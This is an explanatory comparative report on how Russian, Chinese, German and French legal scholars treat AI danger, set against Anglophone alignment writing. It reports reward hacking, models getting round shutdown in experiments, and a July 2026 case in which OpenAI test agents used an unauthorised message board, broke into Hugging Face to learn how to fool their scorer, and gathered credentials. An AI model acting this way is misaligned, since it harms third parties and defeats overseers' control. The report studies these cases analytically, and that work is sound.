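# How Russian, Chinese, German and French legal scholars understand the danger of AI, compared with Anglophone alignment writing

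## Two ways of asking what makes AI dangerous

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their makers, or humanity at large, intend. Researchers and philosophers have written about it mostly in English, and they see the danger in the system itself, because a capable AI may pursue goals that nobody chose for it and people may be unable to stop it. Most legal scholars who write about the dangers of AI in Russia, China, Germany and France begin with older legal concepts, developed for things like theft, railways and guard dogs. Criminal lawyers in Russia and China speak of the social danger of an act, meaning the harm or threat to society that justifies making it a crime. Russian civil law has a special rule for activities that people cannot fully control. In Germany and France, much of the argument is based on human dignity, which is roughly every person's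 claim to count as more than a thing.

### The alignment argument

The argument starts from the fact that developers train modern AI models instead of writing out their behaviour as rules. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that rewarded outputs become more likely. The model's behaviour therefore depends on what earned the reward, which may differ from what the developers intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes two ways this can happen. Sometimes the reward itself is wrong. In one early experiment, people rated a system on whether it grasped a ball with a claw, and the system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. In other cases the reward is right but the system learns the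 wrong behaviour from it. Researchers trained an agent in a simple game to open boxes with keys, in levels that had more boxes than keys. In new levels with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

The gap is harder to see in a language model than in those old toy examples, because a model that aims at the grader's approval and a model that aims at the intended task behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found a way to distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used invented documents to change what models believed the grader rewards, so that it conflicted with what users or developers wanted, and then measured how often the models followed the grader. Models did so more often as training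 went on. In a model deliberately trained to exploit its scoring, the average shift towards the grader was 86%, compared with 33% in the unmodified version.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended two theses that explain why a wrong goal, a nuisance in a weak system, might be worse in a strong one. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence does not guarantee better goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because some things, such as money and computing power, help with nearly any goal. Staying switched on also helps, since a system can do little more to achieve its goals once someone shuts it down.

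The next step in the argument is that a system may resist correction. Correcting a system means changing its goal or stopping it, and either would interfere with its current goal, so a capable system may hide what it is doing. Ngo and his co-authors stress the importance of situational awareness, by which they mean a system's usable knowledge of what it is, how its training works and what its supervisors are looking for. A system with this skill could behave well wherever it predicts that misbehaviour would be noticed. Supervisors who penalise the misbehaviour they catch may then simply be selecting for the kind they miss. The best-known full version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, ends with systems permanently taking power from humanity.

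Alignment writers use two key terms loosely, so they need definitions here. The philosopher David Thorstad lists several definitions of misalignment in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Some define it as having goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, others as unintended behaviour that stems from a problem with the system's objectives. Here, *misaligned goals* are objectives that a system in effect pursues and that differ from those its developers or users intended. "In effect" means that the definition is based on the system's conduct and does not require it to have a mind or a will. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In the severe scenarios that worry alignment writers most, regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Either problem can occur without the other. Anyone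 can switch off a misaligned chatbot, and a malicious owner could order a perfectly obedient system to make itself impossible for anyone to control.

Some Anglophone writers dispute the argument. Thorstad mainly objects that it jumps from "power would be useful to the agent" to "the agent will seize it". Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that catastrophe will follow, the argument has to show that many AI agents would want power so much, and care about so little else, that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity to get it. Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may predict little about an agent unless one already knows something about its final goals.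 He adds that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Experimental evidence on the shutdown step is mixed. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Explicitly telling them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% and 2% in two of them, but only to 72% in the third. A later Google DeepMind study of three leading models found that explaining more clearly how to comply eliminated the effect. Thorstad concludes that these results fall far short of showing that models would resist shutdown with a catastrophe at stake. That limited conclusion seems right, but he was writing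 in June 2026, and events in July bear on part of his case.

### How a code-based legal system reasons

Legal doctrine is scholars' systematic ordering of codes and judgments into concepts that lawyers use to resolve new cases. All four countries have comprehensive codes, which lawyers apply in the same basic way. They find a provision, split it into its conditions and check whether the facts satisfy all of them. Under the central accident rule of the German Civil Code, in force since 1900, anyone who unlawfully and either intentionally or negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right must pay for the damage. If a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist and injures them, the condition of bodily injury is met. The lawyer must still ask whose conduct caused the injury, whether that person was careless, and by what standard to judge carelessness if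 the robot's software chose the route. The code doesn't mention robots, but it can still cover the case if somebody can answer these questions.

When the facts don't fit a rule's conditions well, scholars can stretch the concept, argue by analogy from a related rule, or say the law has a gap and call on the legislature to fill it. Much of the legal writing on AI is a debate over which of these to do. Scholars' opinions have some practical influence. German courts cite academic commentaries, and "the prevailing opinion" among scholars counts as an argument in itself. Courts also shape the law beyond the text of the codes. French judges developed most of modern accident law from a few short articles, and the supreme courts of Russia and China issue general guidance on how to read their codes. The textbook contrast with England and America, where judges reason from earlier cases, is real but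 easy to exaggerate.

Alignment writers usually predict what will happen or estimate how likely it is, while doctrinal legal scholars argue about what the legal consequences should be if it happens. A Russian civil lawyer who proposes a rule for damage by autonomous machines is not making a forecast about superintelligence, and a reader who looks for one will wrongly conclude that the lawyer is complacent.

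Lawyers also attach different consequences to harm, under very different conditions. Under *fault liability*, a person pays because they behaved worse than they should have, like a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a message. Under *strict liability*, a person must compensate harm even if they were not at fault. In German law, for example, the keeper of a car that injures someone while in operation must pay even if nobody drove carelessly, unless the cause was something like a natural disaster. The usual justification is that whoever runs a risk for their own benefit should bear its cost. Because strict liability requires compensation without implying blame, an insurer can take it over.

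Criminal guilt cannot pass to an insurer, because punishment expresses blame. Guilt requires an act that a statute defines as a crime, intention or, where the statute allows it, negligence, and an offender able to understand the act and refrain from it. German law treats all children under fourteen as incapable of guilt. French and Chinese courts can convict companies of crimes, but German and Russian courts cannot. A single accident with an AI system might therefore leave its owner strictly liable, its developer free of fault and nobody guilty of a crime. The scholars disagree about whether that result is acceptable.

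### Why "Western" is the wrong word

The main contrast here is between Anglophone alignment writing and legal doctrine, rather than between Western and non-Western thinking. German and French lawyers share more method with colleagues in Moscow and Beijing than with the philosophers quoted above. These legal traditions have long borrowed from one another. Russian civil law belongs to the continental family, China's civil code draws heavily on German models, and Chinese criminal law took its theory of crime largely from the Soviet Union. English-speaking lawyers also ask the same kinds of questions about AI as lawyers elsewhere. Both alignment writing and legal doctrine have dissenters, such as Thorstad, who disputes Bostrom's thesis.

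Legal scholarship and alignment writing can be compared on three questions: what is dangerous (an act, a thing, an activity or a system), what it threatens, and who must answer for it. In alignment writing, the firm answer to the first is the system and its goals, and the usual answer to the second is human control over the future, or human survival. The third hardly enters the argument, which would be the same whoever had built the system. Lawyers can hardly leave that question for last, because a legal claim cannot proceed without a defendant.

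### A test case: the break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent here is a model that works through many steps on its own, using software tools. The case suits the three questions because the harm was real, the facts are unusually well documented, and no human ordered the break-in.

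OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a test program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents had no permitted access to the internet and were supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

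They discussed them on an unauthorised message board within an internal service that many agents shared. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research took part in the investigation. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the required proof without solving the tasks, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and only secondarily to find answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer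 made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The models write out their reasoning before they act, and this record makes the case hard for more than one theory to explain. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but that over 90% of the 533 agents it tracked through the period still quickly joined in. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it judged the intrusion unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". A few refused outright, and some took steps to block the transfer of private data. Thorstad had argued that language models' good grasp of morality makes gross misalignment less likely, citing a chatbot's sensible refusal to give people tumours for the sake of cancer research. In July, most of the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and joined it anyway. But nothing in their conduct suggests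 that they wanted power over humanity, and Redwood researcher Greenblatt's own summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

So the agents' goals were misaligned in the sense defined above. Some of them also began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group later, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. It is less clear whether this was a loss of control. For days nobody at OpenAI was directing the agents or understood what they were doing, but after the company's security staff noticed on 19 July, they were able to begin stopping the runs.

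The record also covers what people at OpenAI did, and lawyers will look at that first. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what that meant, and the tests resumed. The company ran them without the safeguards used for its public products, and later found that its normal product setup can cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also did not run its system for monitoring the models' reasoning on these tests, which it estimates would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. METR examined none of this because its agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's safeguards or the training that produced the behaviour. Its team had six days on the premises, relied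 heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts and could not question the main model.

Hugging Face did not at first know who was responsible for the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models. The company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model and reported it to the police. OpenAI made the connection four days later.

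Since then the third question has reached the courts in California. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on a new state law, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of its case, which OpenAI calls completely without merit. In November the state also sued. Its central allegation, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, is that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper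 oversight. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, thereby presenting as a property of the technology what the state presents as a company's decision to run a test.

Both suits rest on California law. Where this report later applies Russian, Chinese, German or French doctrine to the break-in, the reasoning is its own unless it cites a scholar.

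## The social danger of an act in Russian and Chinese criminal law

Article 14 of the Russian Criminal Code defines a crime as a socially dangerous act that is committed with guilt and that the code prohibits under threat of punishment. An act that formally matches an offence in the code is not a crime if it is so trivial that it presents no social danger. Article 13 of the Chinese criminal law works in much the same way. It lists acts against interests ranging from the sovereignty of the state to private property and citizens' rights, and adds "any other act that endangers the society", provided that the law makes the act punishable. There is no crime if the circumstances are "manifestly minor" and the harm is not serious (National People's Congress, *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*, official translation, 2020).

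Social danger is the harm or threat to protected social relations that justifies making an act a crime. "Social relations" is a Soviet term that Russian lawyers still use. On this view, someone who steals a bicycle attacks the relation of ownership between people, and the bicycle is only the means. Chinese scholars usually speak of "social harmfulness" (社会危害性), which this report treats as the same idea.

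Russian lawyers distinguish the character of social danger from its degree. Character depends mainly on what the act attacks, so murder differs in character from theft. Degree depends on things like the size of the loss, the method and the offender's role. Two thefts have the same character, but stealing a pensioner's savings has a higher degree of danger than stealing a bicycle. Article 6 of the Russian code requires punishment to fit both character and degree.

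The rule on trivial acts affects how China handles drunk driving. It is a crime there to drive with 80 milligrams or more of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Since December 2023, however, guidance from the country's highest judicial and police authorities has allowed officials to treat drivers below 150 milligrams as trivial cases if there are no aggravating factors.

German law reaches a similar result by different means. Its criminal code has no general test of what makes an act deserve punishment, so taking a pencil is theft, but the prosecutor may drop the case if the guilt is slight and the public has no interest in a trial. Scholars explain why acts deserve punishment through the *protected legal good* (Rechtsgut), an interest such as life, health or property that an offence must injure or endanger. Many of them also use the concept to criticise legislation, arguing that a statute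 that protects no such good merely enforces morals. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to be bound by that argument in a 2008 case about sibling incest. Social danger has a firmer legal footing because Russian and Chinese law include it in the definition of crime, so a defence lawyer in either country can argue in court that it was absent.

### From the 1922 code to the present one

The concept of social danger comes from what Soviet lawyers called the *material definition* of crime. A formal definition treats whatever the statute prohibits as a crime, and a material definition adds the reason for the prohibition. The 1922 code of Soviet Russia defined crime as any socially dangerous act or omission that threatened the foundations of the Soviet order. If no article covered such an act, judges could punish it under the article on the most similar crime. Borisova, in *Socio-Political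 Conditionality of Criminal Law*, compares that code with today's and argues that the differences follow from social and political conditions.

The Soviet Union abolished conviction by analogy in 1958. China allowed it in its first criminal law, of 1979, and dropped it in 1997. Courts in Russia and China can no longer convict a person of something the statute does not define as a crime, as a Soviet judge could in 1922 on the grounds that the act was socially dangerous. Apart from setting the sentence, a judge can now use social danger only to acquit a person whose act the statute does cover.

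### Which conduct involving AI should be a crime?

Legislators and scholars also use social danger to argue for new offences. Russia's Constitutional Court held in 2001 that the state may punish socially dangerous acts if they are common enough to cause substantial harm and other legal means cannot prevent them. Begishev (2021), in *Social Conditionality of Criminal Legal Regulation of Public Relations Related to Robotics*, quotes this ruling and applies the concept to robots. He argues that robots most threaten the peace and security of humanity, human life and health, living nature, and material objects. His examples include the robot arm that killed a worker at a Ford plant in 1979, the experimental Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and drones that carry drugs into prisons. He gives six grounds for regulating robots through criminal law, including their rapid spread,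 military use and growing autonomy.

Begishev's cases are poor evidence of a danger peculiar to AI. The arm at the Ford plant had nothing anyone would now call intelligence, a drug-carrying drone does what its pilot wants, and he takes several incidents from popular lists on the web. His classification of what people do with robots is more useful. Someone may build a robot to commit an offence, disable the functions that stop it from hurting people, build one capable of hurting people, or build one without realising that others could use it for harm. The last person neither intends nor foresees the harm. Calling the conduct socially dangerous may be reasonable, but Article 5 of the Russian code rules out punishment for harm without guilt.

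Ilya Mosechkin, a criminal lawyer at Vyatka State University in Kirov, makes the fullest recent case for new offences. In *The Social Grounds for Criminal-Law Protection of Relations Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he goes through the criteria for making something a crime one by one. He argues that the value of what the law would protect is high because AI has become part of the key areas of life. He finds considerable social danger both in crimes that people commit with AI and in attacks on AI systems, since these can do great harm, happen on a large scale and often go undetected. He also argues that they are becoming steadily more common and that the state cannot counter them without criminal law.

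His next criterion is whether existing law is enough. He concludes that it is not, because the code does not fully cover methods such as sabotaging a model's training or "adversarial attacks", in which someone feeds a model an input designed to make it fail. His last criterion is public demand, and as evidence of it he cites opinion polls, official documents, interviews and scholarly works.

The argument about gaps is the strongest of these, because anyone can check it against the criminal code. Chapter 28 punishes computer crimes such as unlawful access to data and the spread of malicious programs. But someone can make a driverless car misread a road sign by sticking a patterned patch on the sign, without gaining access to the car's computer or planting a program in it. The argument from public demand is weaker, because a poll showing that people fear AI doesn't show that a new offence would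 deter anyone.

Mosechkin would make the use of AI an aggravating feature of existing offences and make it a crime to create AI for criminal purposes. He would add offences to Chapter 28 that directly protect AI systems, and change the chapter's title to name AI as substantially different from other computer programs. He would also punish the improper creation or training of an AI system if it has grave consequences. This last proposal comes closest to the concerns of alignment writers, because it covers developers who trained a system badly but had no criminal purpose. Mosechkin accepts it only if comprehensive regulation of AI is in place. Without such regulation, a court would have no standard for deciding what "improper" training is.

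Lapshin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Technology as a Potential Threat to Public Security Protected by Criminal Law*, had already rejected the idea of an aggravating feature. He argued that no existing "smart machine" could act beyond human awareness and control, so AI was merely a means of committing crimes. He therefore considered the articles on public safety, transport and computer information sufficient, with those on negligent offences against life and health as a last resort. Rashitkhanov (2026), in *Transformation of Crime under the Influence of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that AI changes how people commit crimes but not the essence of those crimes. For example, he classes a swindler's act as fraud whether it is carried out by telephone, face to face or with AI.

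But Rashitkhanov's own figures give Mosechkin some support. Automation lets a fraudster send more than a thousand deceptive messages a minute instead of five. A service called OnlyFake sold AI-generated images of identity documents for $15 each and could produce up to 20,000 a day. In Russian doctrine, this raises the degree of the crime's social danger but doesn't change its character. However, a court can already consider the number of victims and the money lost, and a heavier penalty for any use of AI would also apply to a fraudster who only used a chatbot to correct the spelling in one letter.

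At the end of 2025, neither country's criminal code had an offence specific to AI. China's legislature had last amended its criminal law in 2023, mainly to deal with corruption in private companies. Police and prosecutors applied general offences to AI cases. In 2023, for example, police in China's Gansu province used the old and very broad offence of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble" to detain a man suspected of using ChatGPT to invent news of a fatal train crash.

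### Can a system be socially dangerous?

Suppose that OpenAI's test of July 2026 had taken place in Moscow or Shanghai. The intrusion into Hugging Face looks like an ordinary computer crime, except that no human carried it out or ordered it. A criminal lawyer would therefore look for human acts behind it, and would find several. People at the company ran the test without its usual safeguards and monitoring, and resumed it after one team had seen signs of trouble. In both countries, omissions count as acts, and a threat of harm is enough for social danger. Begishev quotes the criminal-law scholar Natalya Lopashenko, who writes that danger concerns bad consequences that are expected but have not yet happened. Running the test was arguably dangerous in this sense before any agent attacked anything.

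In both countries the conduct was probably socially dangerous but not criminal, unless a prosecutor could prove more than the public record contains. Neither code has an article on the careless testing of AI. The nearest Russian provision, Article 274, punishes people who break the operating rules of computer systems, but only if this destroys, blocks, alters or copies data and causes major damage. Mosechkin's proposed offence of improper creation or training would fit the facts better, though prosecutors would struggle to show grave consequences, since the known damage to Hugging Face was limited. China, unlike Russia, could charge the company itself, but only with an offence that the statute extends to organisations.

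On this analysis, the danger lies in how people ran the test. An alignment writer cares most that hundreds of agents recognised the attack as unethical and joined it anyway. If OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution and the agents had still got out, an alignment writer would be more worried, because good precautions had failed. A criminal lawyer would find less to object to, since under Article 16 of the Chinese law harm from unforeseeable causes is not a crime.

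Some Russian scholars call AI itself socially dangerous. Begishev writes that the activity of robots and AI can count as socially dangerous, and cites Mosechkin's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Liability* (2019) in support. *On the Significance of Artificial Intelligence in Criminal Law* (Bukalerova, Utorova and Sizov, 2020) discusses criminal acts committed "by" AI as well as those committed with it. In different passages, Begishev describes acts involving robots, the social relations around robotics, and the robots themselves as dangerous.

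Extending the concept of social danger to robots is coherent, even though Article 14 concerns acts and a robot is a thing, because Russian law already separates social danger from guilt. Under Article 21, a person who could not understand or control their actions because of a mental disorder may commit a "socially dangerous act" without criminal responsibility, and the court may order compulsory treatment. A legislature could write a similar rule for machines. A court would find that a system had acted in a socially dangerous way and order somebody to retrain it or switch it off, without deciding whether it was guilty. But the rule would add little, because a regulator can give the same order without any finding about the machine's act if the owner still controls the system, and the court's order is useless if nobody does.

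Lapshin, by contrast, argues that the conduct of a truly independent AI would fall outside the concept of social danger, because people assess social danger in their relations with one another. His reasons for fearing such a system resemble Bostrom's. He argues that humans learn what is good or harmful through upbringing, and that nobody knows how to instil this in a machine or can predict what will guide it instead. The machine might reasonably conclude that people are an obstacle, and humanity would then die out or live as wild animals do now, within limits set by AI. Criminal law would be useless by then, so Lapshin wants it to intervene earlier. He would treat any AI that can function independently of human awareness and will as a weapon of mass destruction, and punish people for developing or using it. Under this proposal, the concept of social danger does cover loss of control, because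 building the system is itself the dangerous act.

Lapshin's evidence for this is thin. He relies on a forecast by Russian neurophysiologists that a full artificial copy of the human brain will exist within 20 to 30 years, and he assumes that a machine has to copy the brain before it can escape control. He also believed that programmers had written every possible decision into existing systems in advance. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence for Criminal Purposes* (2021) had already pointed out that developers train modern systems instead of programming them. The agents of July 2026 worked for days without anyone at OpenAI understanding what they were doing. By Lapshin's test, they came close to the kind of AI he wanted to outlaw.

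Rashitkhanov understands loss of control more narrowly. He lists it among seven ways AI is changing crime, but as something that happens during a crime. The July break-in fits his category badly because nobody at OpenAI set out to commit a crime.

### Is the concept too elastic?

Many lawyers complain that nobody can say exactly what social danger is. Until 1998 the Russian code explained that a trivial act was one that caused no harm and created no threat of harm. Parliament then deleted the explanation without replacing it. In *The Triviality of an Act in Criminal Law*, Khudyakov reports an older survey in which 75% of law-enforcement staff had difficulty applying the rule on trivial acts.

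The Russian paper *On the Definition of the Concept of Crime in the Criminal Code* argues that all offences, even administrative ones, are socially dangerous, so danger cannot be what distinguishes a crime. It proposes removing social danger from the definition and defining a crime simply as an action that the code prohibits. Begishev agrees that all offences are socially dangerous but rejects the conclusion, because he thinks crimes are more dangerous than other offences in both character and degree. In China, Chen Xingliang of Peking University argued in 2000 that social danger no longer belonged in the interpretation of criminal law, because courts could now convict only under an explicit provision. He proposed replacing it with the German idea of the legal good.

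Lopashenko defends the concept but admits that it leaves much to judgment, because precise criteria are very hard to devise. A stronger defence is that judges can no longer use it to create crimes. A vague rule that can only be used to acquit does much less damage than one that can be used to convict, and German prosecutors have at least as much discretion when they drop trivial cases. This defence doesn't extend to making new law, where the concept can support almost any proposal. Mosechkin believes that the use of AI makes a crime dangerous enough for a heavier penalty, Lapshin believes that it adds nothing, and the concept offers no way to decide between them. Comparing the losses and the number of victims in frauds committed with and without AI would be a start.

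## Whether a machine can have a will and be guilty

Even when an act is socially dangerous, a court needs someone to convict. Russian and Chinese lawyers use the term *subject of crime* for someone who can commit a crime and be punished for it, which requires understanding and will. Under Article 19 of the Russian criminal code, only sane human beings above a minimum age qualify. Chinese law also includes companies and other organisations. It excuses mentally ill people who cause harm while unable to recognise or control what they are doing, and Chinese scholars have made those two abilities the general test of criminal capacity. Since about 2017, they have debated whether a machine could pass it.

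### Liu Xianquan's argument

The most prominent supporter of machine guilt is Liu Xianquan of the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. In *The Evolution of Criminal Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he sorts machines by how much of their conduct people still decide. An ordinary robot cannot learn. His example is a cash machine, which checks cards and passwords because a programmer gave it that one ability. Weak AI, such as Go programs and driverless cars, learns but acts within a program that people wrote. *Strong AI*, as Chinese criminal lawyers use the term, is a hypothetical system that forms its own will and acts outside its designers' program. In English, the term often means a machine as capable as a human.

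Liu Xianquan takes the idea of machine recognition literally, as his analysis of cash machines shows. He argues that a thief who uses someone else's card with the right password deceives the machine, so this is fraud, just as it would be with a bank clerk. In 2006 Xu Ting withdrew more than 170,000 yuan from a faulty machine when his account held about 170. Liu Xianquan classes this as theft, because Xu used his own card and password and so deceived nobody, and compares it to taking property from a mentally ill person. He also estimates the "human" share of each kind of machine, at 10–30% for ordinary robots, 50–70% for weak AI and at least 90% for strong AI, but does not explain how this share could be measured.

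His argument for punishing strong AI is that criminal responsibility rests on self-determination, so if the power to decide passes from people to a machine, responsibility has to pass with it. He also holds that criminal capacity requires recognition and control. A strong AI would have both, he argues, because it could perceive facts through its sensors, judge its conduct by the moral and legal norms in its program, and decide for itself whether to act. If it chose to do something seriously harmful to society, it would therefore be a subject of crime. If it acted together with its developer or user, they would be accomplices.

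Liu Xianquan supports this with the history of corporate crime. China's criminal law of 1979 did not cover organisations, partly because nobody can imprison a company. The legislature later made them criminally liable, with fines as the punishment. Liu concludes that lawmakers first decide what is a crime and can then devise a punishment to suit the offender. For a strong AI without a body, he suggests deleting the data it needs to offend, which he likens to cutting off a murderer's hands. A court could also order changes to its program that remove its independent recognition and control, or have the program deleted as a death penalty. A robot with a body could lose its freedom of movement while technicians loaded ethical and legal norms into it, and they could scrap it if that failed. If the law ever let robots own property, courts could fine them.

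Liu Xianquan's *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Emergence of Criminal Capacity* (2024) extends the argument to systems like ChatGPT. He considers them weak AI for now, and his *Criminal Law Protection of Citizens' Privacy Rights in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps the same three stages. But he argues that they cannot be ruled out as subjects of crime merely because they are not human, are not alive, have no brain and cannot serve any existing sentence. Borrowing from Kant, he argues that they may, like humans, be subject to moral laws as well as laws of nature, so lawyers can presume that they may have free will.

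The four denials remove objections without showing that any system has a will, so the argument depends on the presumption. Courts presume that adults are sane because nearly all adults are, but nobody has comparable experience of machines. Some younger scholars still favour a similar view. In *Criminal Law Regulation of Generative Artificial Intelligence such as ChatGPT*, Maimaiti Usman (2024) criticises colleagues for treating generative AI only as a tool, because he expects it to reach a stage of real "wisdom" at which it could easily give rise to crime.

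### Could a machine form a will?

Ye Liangfang of Zhejiang University noticed that supporters and opponents of criminal responsibility for AI were often discussing different machines. Supporters meant a future strong AI, while opponents replied that present systems are only tools, which supporters already accept. Ye's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Qualified Subject of Criminal Responsibility?* (2019) therefore makes the bolder claim that strong AI will never exist, because machines cannot acquire human cognition, consciousness or emotion.

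On cognition, Ye argues that each machine excels only in a single field. He attributes Deep Blue's victory at chess and AlphaGo's at Go to huge amounts of data and brute computation. He doubts that engineers can ever give machines common sense, since they would have to spell out everything a three-year-old knows about picking up a toy block. This part of his argument has proved wrong, because language models have absorbed a great deal of common sense from text without anyone writing it down as rules, and a single model can now draft a contract, explain a joke and write software.

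His argument about consciousness doesn't depend on how capable machines are. He believes that engineers can't install consciousness from outside and that it can't arise inside a machine, because human consciousness develops as a person grows up. He adds that people will always hold the off switch. In his view, it is contradictory to believe both that a machine could decide for itself and that people could always stop it. But the two are compatible, just as a prisoner has a will even though the guards can lock the cell. The switch is also useful only to someone who knows there is a reason to use it, and for days in July 2026 nobody at OpenAI knew there was one.

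Feng Wenjie and Li Yongsheng (2020), in *The Legal and Philosophical Case against AI as a Subject of Criminal Responsibility*, accuse supporters of Liu Xianquan's thesis of a mechanical view of humans, as if a person were a set of functions that an engineer could copy. For them man is the measure of all things, and even strong AI remains an electrical product that people can control and should use for their own free development. Their claim that people can control strong AI is weak, because Chinese lawyers define strong AI as a system that acts beyond its program, and Feng and Li are describing a different kind of machine.

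Liu Xianquan rejects the claim that only humans can be guilty. He argues that the main difference between a human and a robot is life, but that companies are not alive and the law still punishes them (quoted in Liu Renwen 2020, *The Criminal Risks of Intelligent Agents and the Attribution of Responsibility*). Ye and Liu Renwen both respond that a company decides through the people who run it, and Ye adds that a fine costs shareholders money and so gives them a reason to improve the company. They are right that the comparison is limited. Corporate crime shows that a court can convict something that isn't alive, but a company always has people behind it whom the conviction can influence, and Liu Xianquan's strong AI would not.

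More recent opponents disagree about whether the question belongs to cognitive science or to criminal law. Zhen Hang (2024), in *The Negation of the "Subjectivity" of Artificial Intelligence in Criminal Law*, thinks that criminal law cannot answer it alone and draws on cognitive science to argue that AI only simulates the lower levels of human cognition. Ren Yanjun and Nie Ran (2024), in *The Negation of the Subjective Qualification of Criminal Liability of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, also doubt that strong AI will arrive, but add that even if it did, its recognition and control would have no meaning in criminal law. Zhen's argument, like Ye's, could fail if the technology changes, but no new model could refute Ren and Nie's second claim, because it is about whom criminal law is for.

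### A false problem?

Liu Yanhong of Southeast University in Nanjing considers most of the debate a waste of effort. In her *Critique of the Anti-Intellectualisation of AI Legal Studies* (2019), she accuses colleagues of calling anything automatic "AI" and then inventing problems about it. Many of these colleagues began with a robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, which she describes as an ordinary automated machine involved in an industrial accident. Automatic machines are not new in China, which has had cash machines since 1987. Liu Xianquan had cited Sophia, the talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017, as a precedent, but Liu Yanhong argues that Sophia was a publicity stunt.

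She also finds a paradox in preparing criminal law for strong AI. A machine cleverer than humans and with a will of its own would have no reason to accept rules that lawyers wrote for it years earlier, and by then it might be making laws for humans.

Liu Xianquan had already replied to the charge of idle speculation. Stephen Hawking and others had warned that AI might destroy humanity, but some business leaders, such as the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, had dismissed the danger. Liu trusts the scientists more because companies have money at stake. He argues that if lawyers prepare for strong AI and it never comes, they have only worried for nothing, but if they wait and it does come, people may no longer be able to control it. Making criminal law also takes a long time.

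The wager is a reasonable argument for preparing, but a poor argument for writing punishments for robots. A rule that lets a court delete a criminal robot helps only if somebody can still catch the robot, and in Liu Xianquan's worst case nobody can. The Russian scholar Lapshin proposes punishing people for developing or using uncontrollable AI, and that law would at least apply while people were still in charge.

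Liu Renwen, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, takes a position between them. He argues against Liu Yanhong that the danger is real, even if the legal response to it is wrong. His evidence includes fatal accidents with driverless cars, but also the case of the Volkswagen robot, which she had given good reasons to leave out. He nevertheless rejects punishing machines. He argues that criminal responsibility requires not only recognition and control, which animals have in some form, but also the ability to understand social rules.

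Instead he suggests what European lawyers call safety measures, which respond to a future danger without blaming anyone for a past act. If there were evidence that a system had seriously harmed people and would go on doing so, a court could hear technical experts and order the danger removed. Russian courts treat people who commit dangerous acts while insane in a similar way. The court would not have to answer any questions about the machine's mind, but the proposal still assumes that somebody can carry out the order.

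### Punishment or repair

Ye ties emotion to the purpose of punishment. He relies on theories from Jeremy Bentham and the German jurist Feuerbach, in which a penalty deters because the offender expects more pain from it than pleasure from the crime. On this view, punishment cannot deter a machine that feels neither pain nor pleasure. Engineers can make robots that display emotions, but Ye regards these as imitation. He cites a 1522 case in which a church court in the French town of Autun tried rats for eating barley, and calls such trials a farce because the animals could not connect the proceedings with what they had done.

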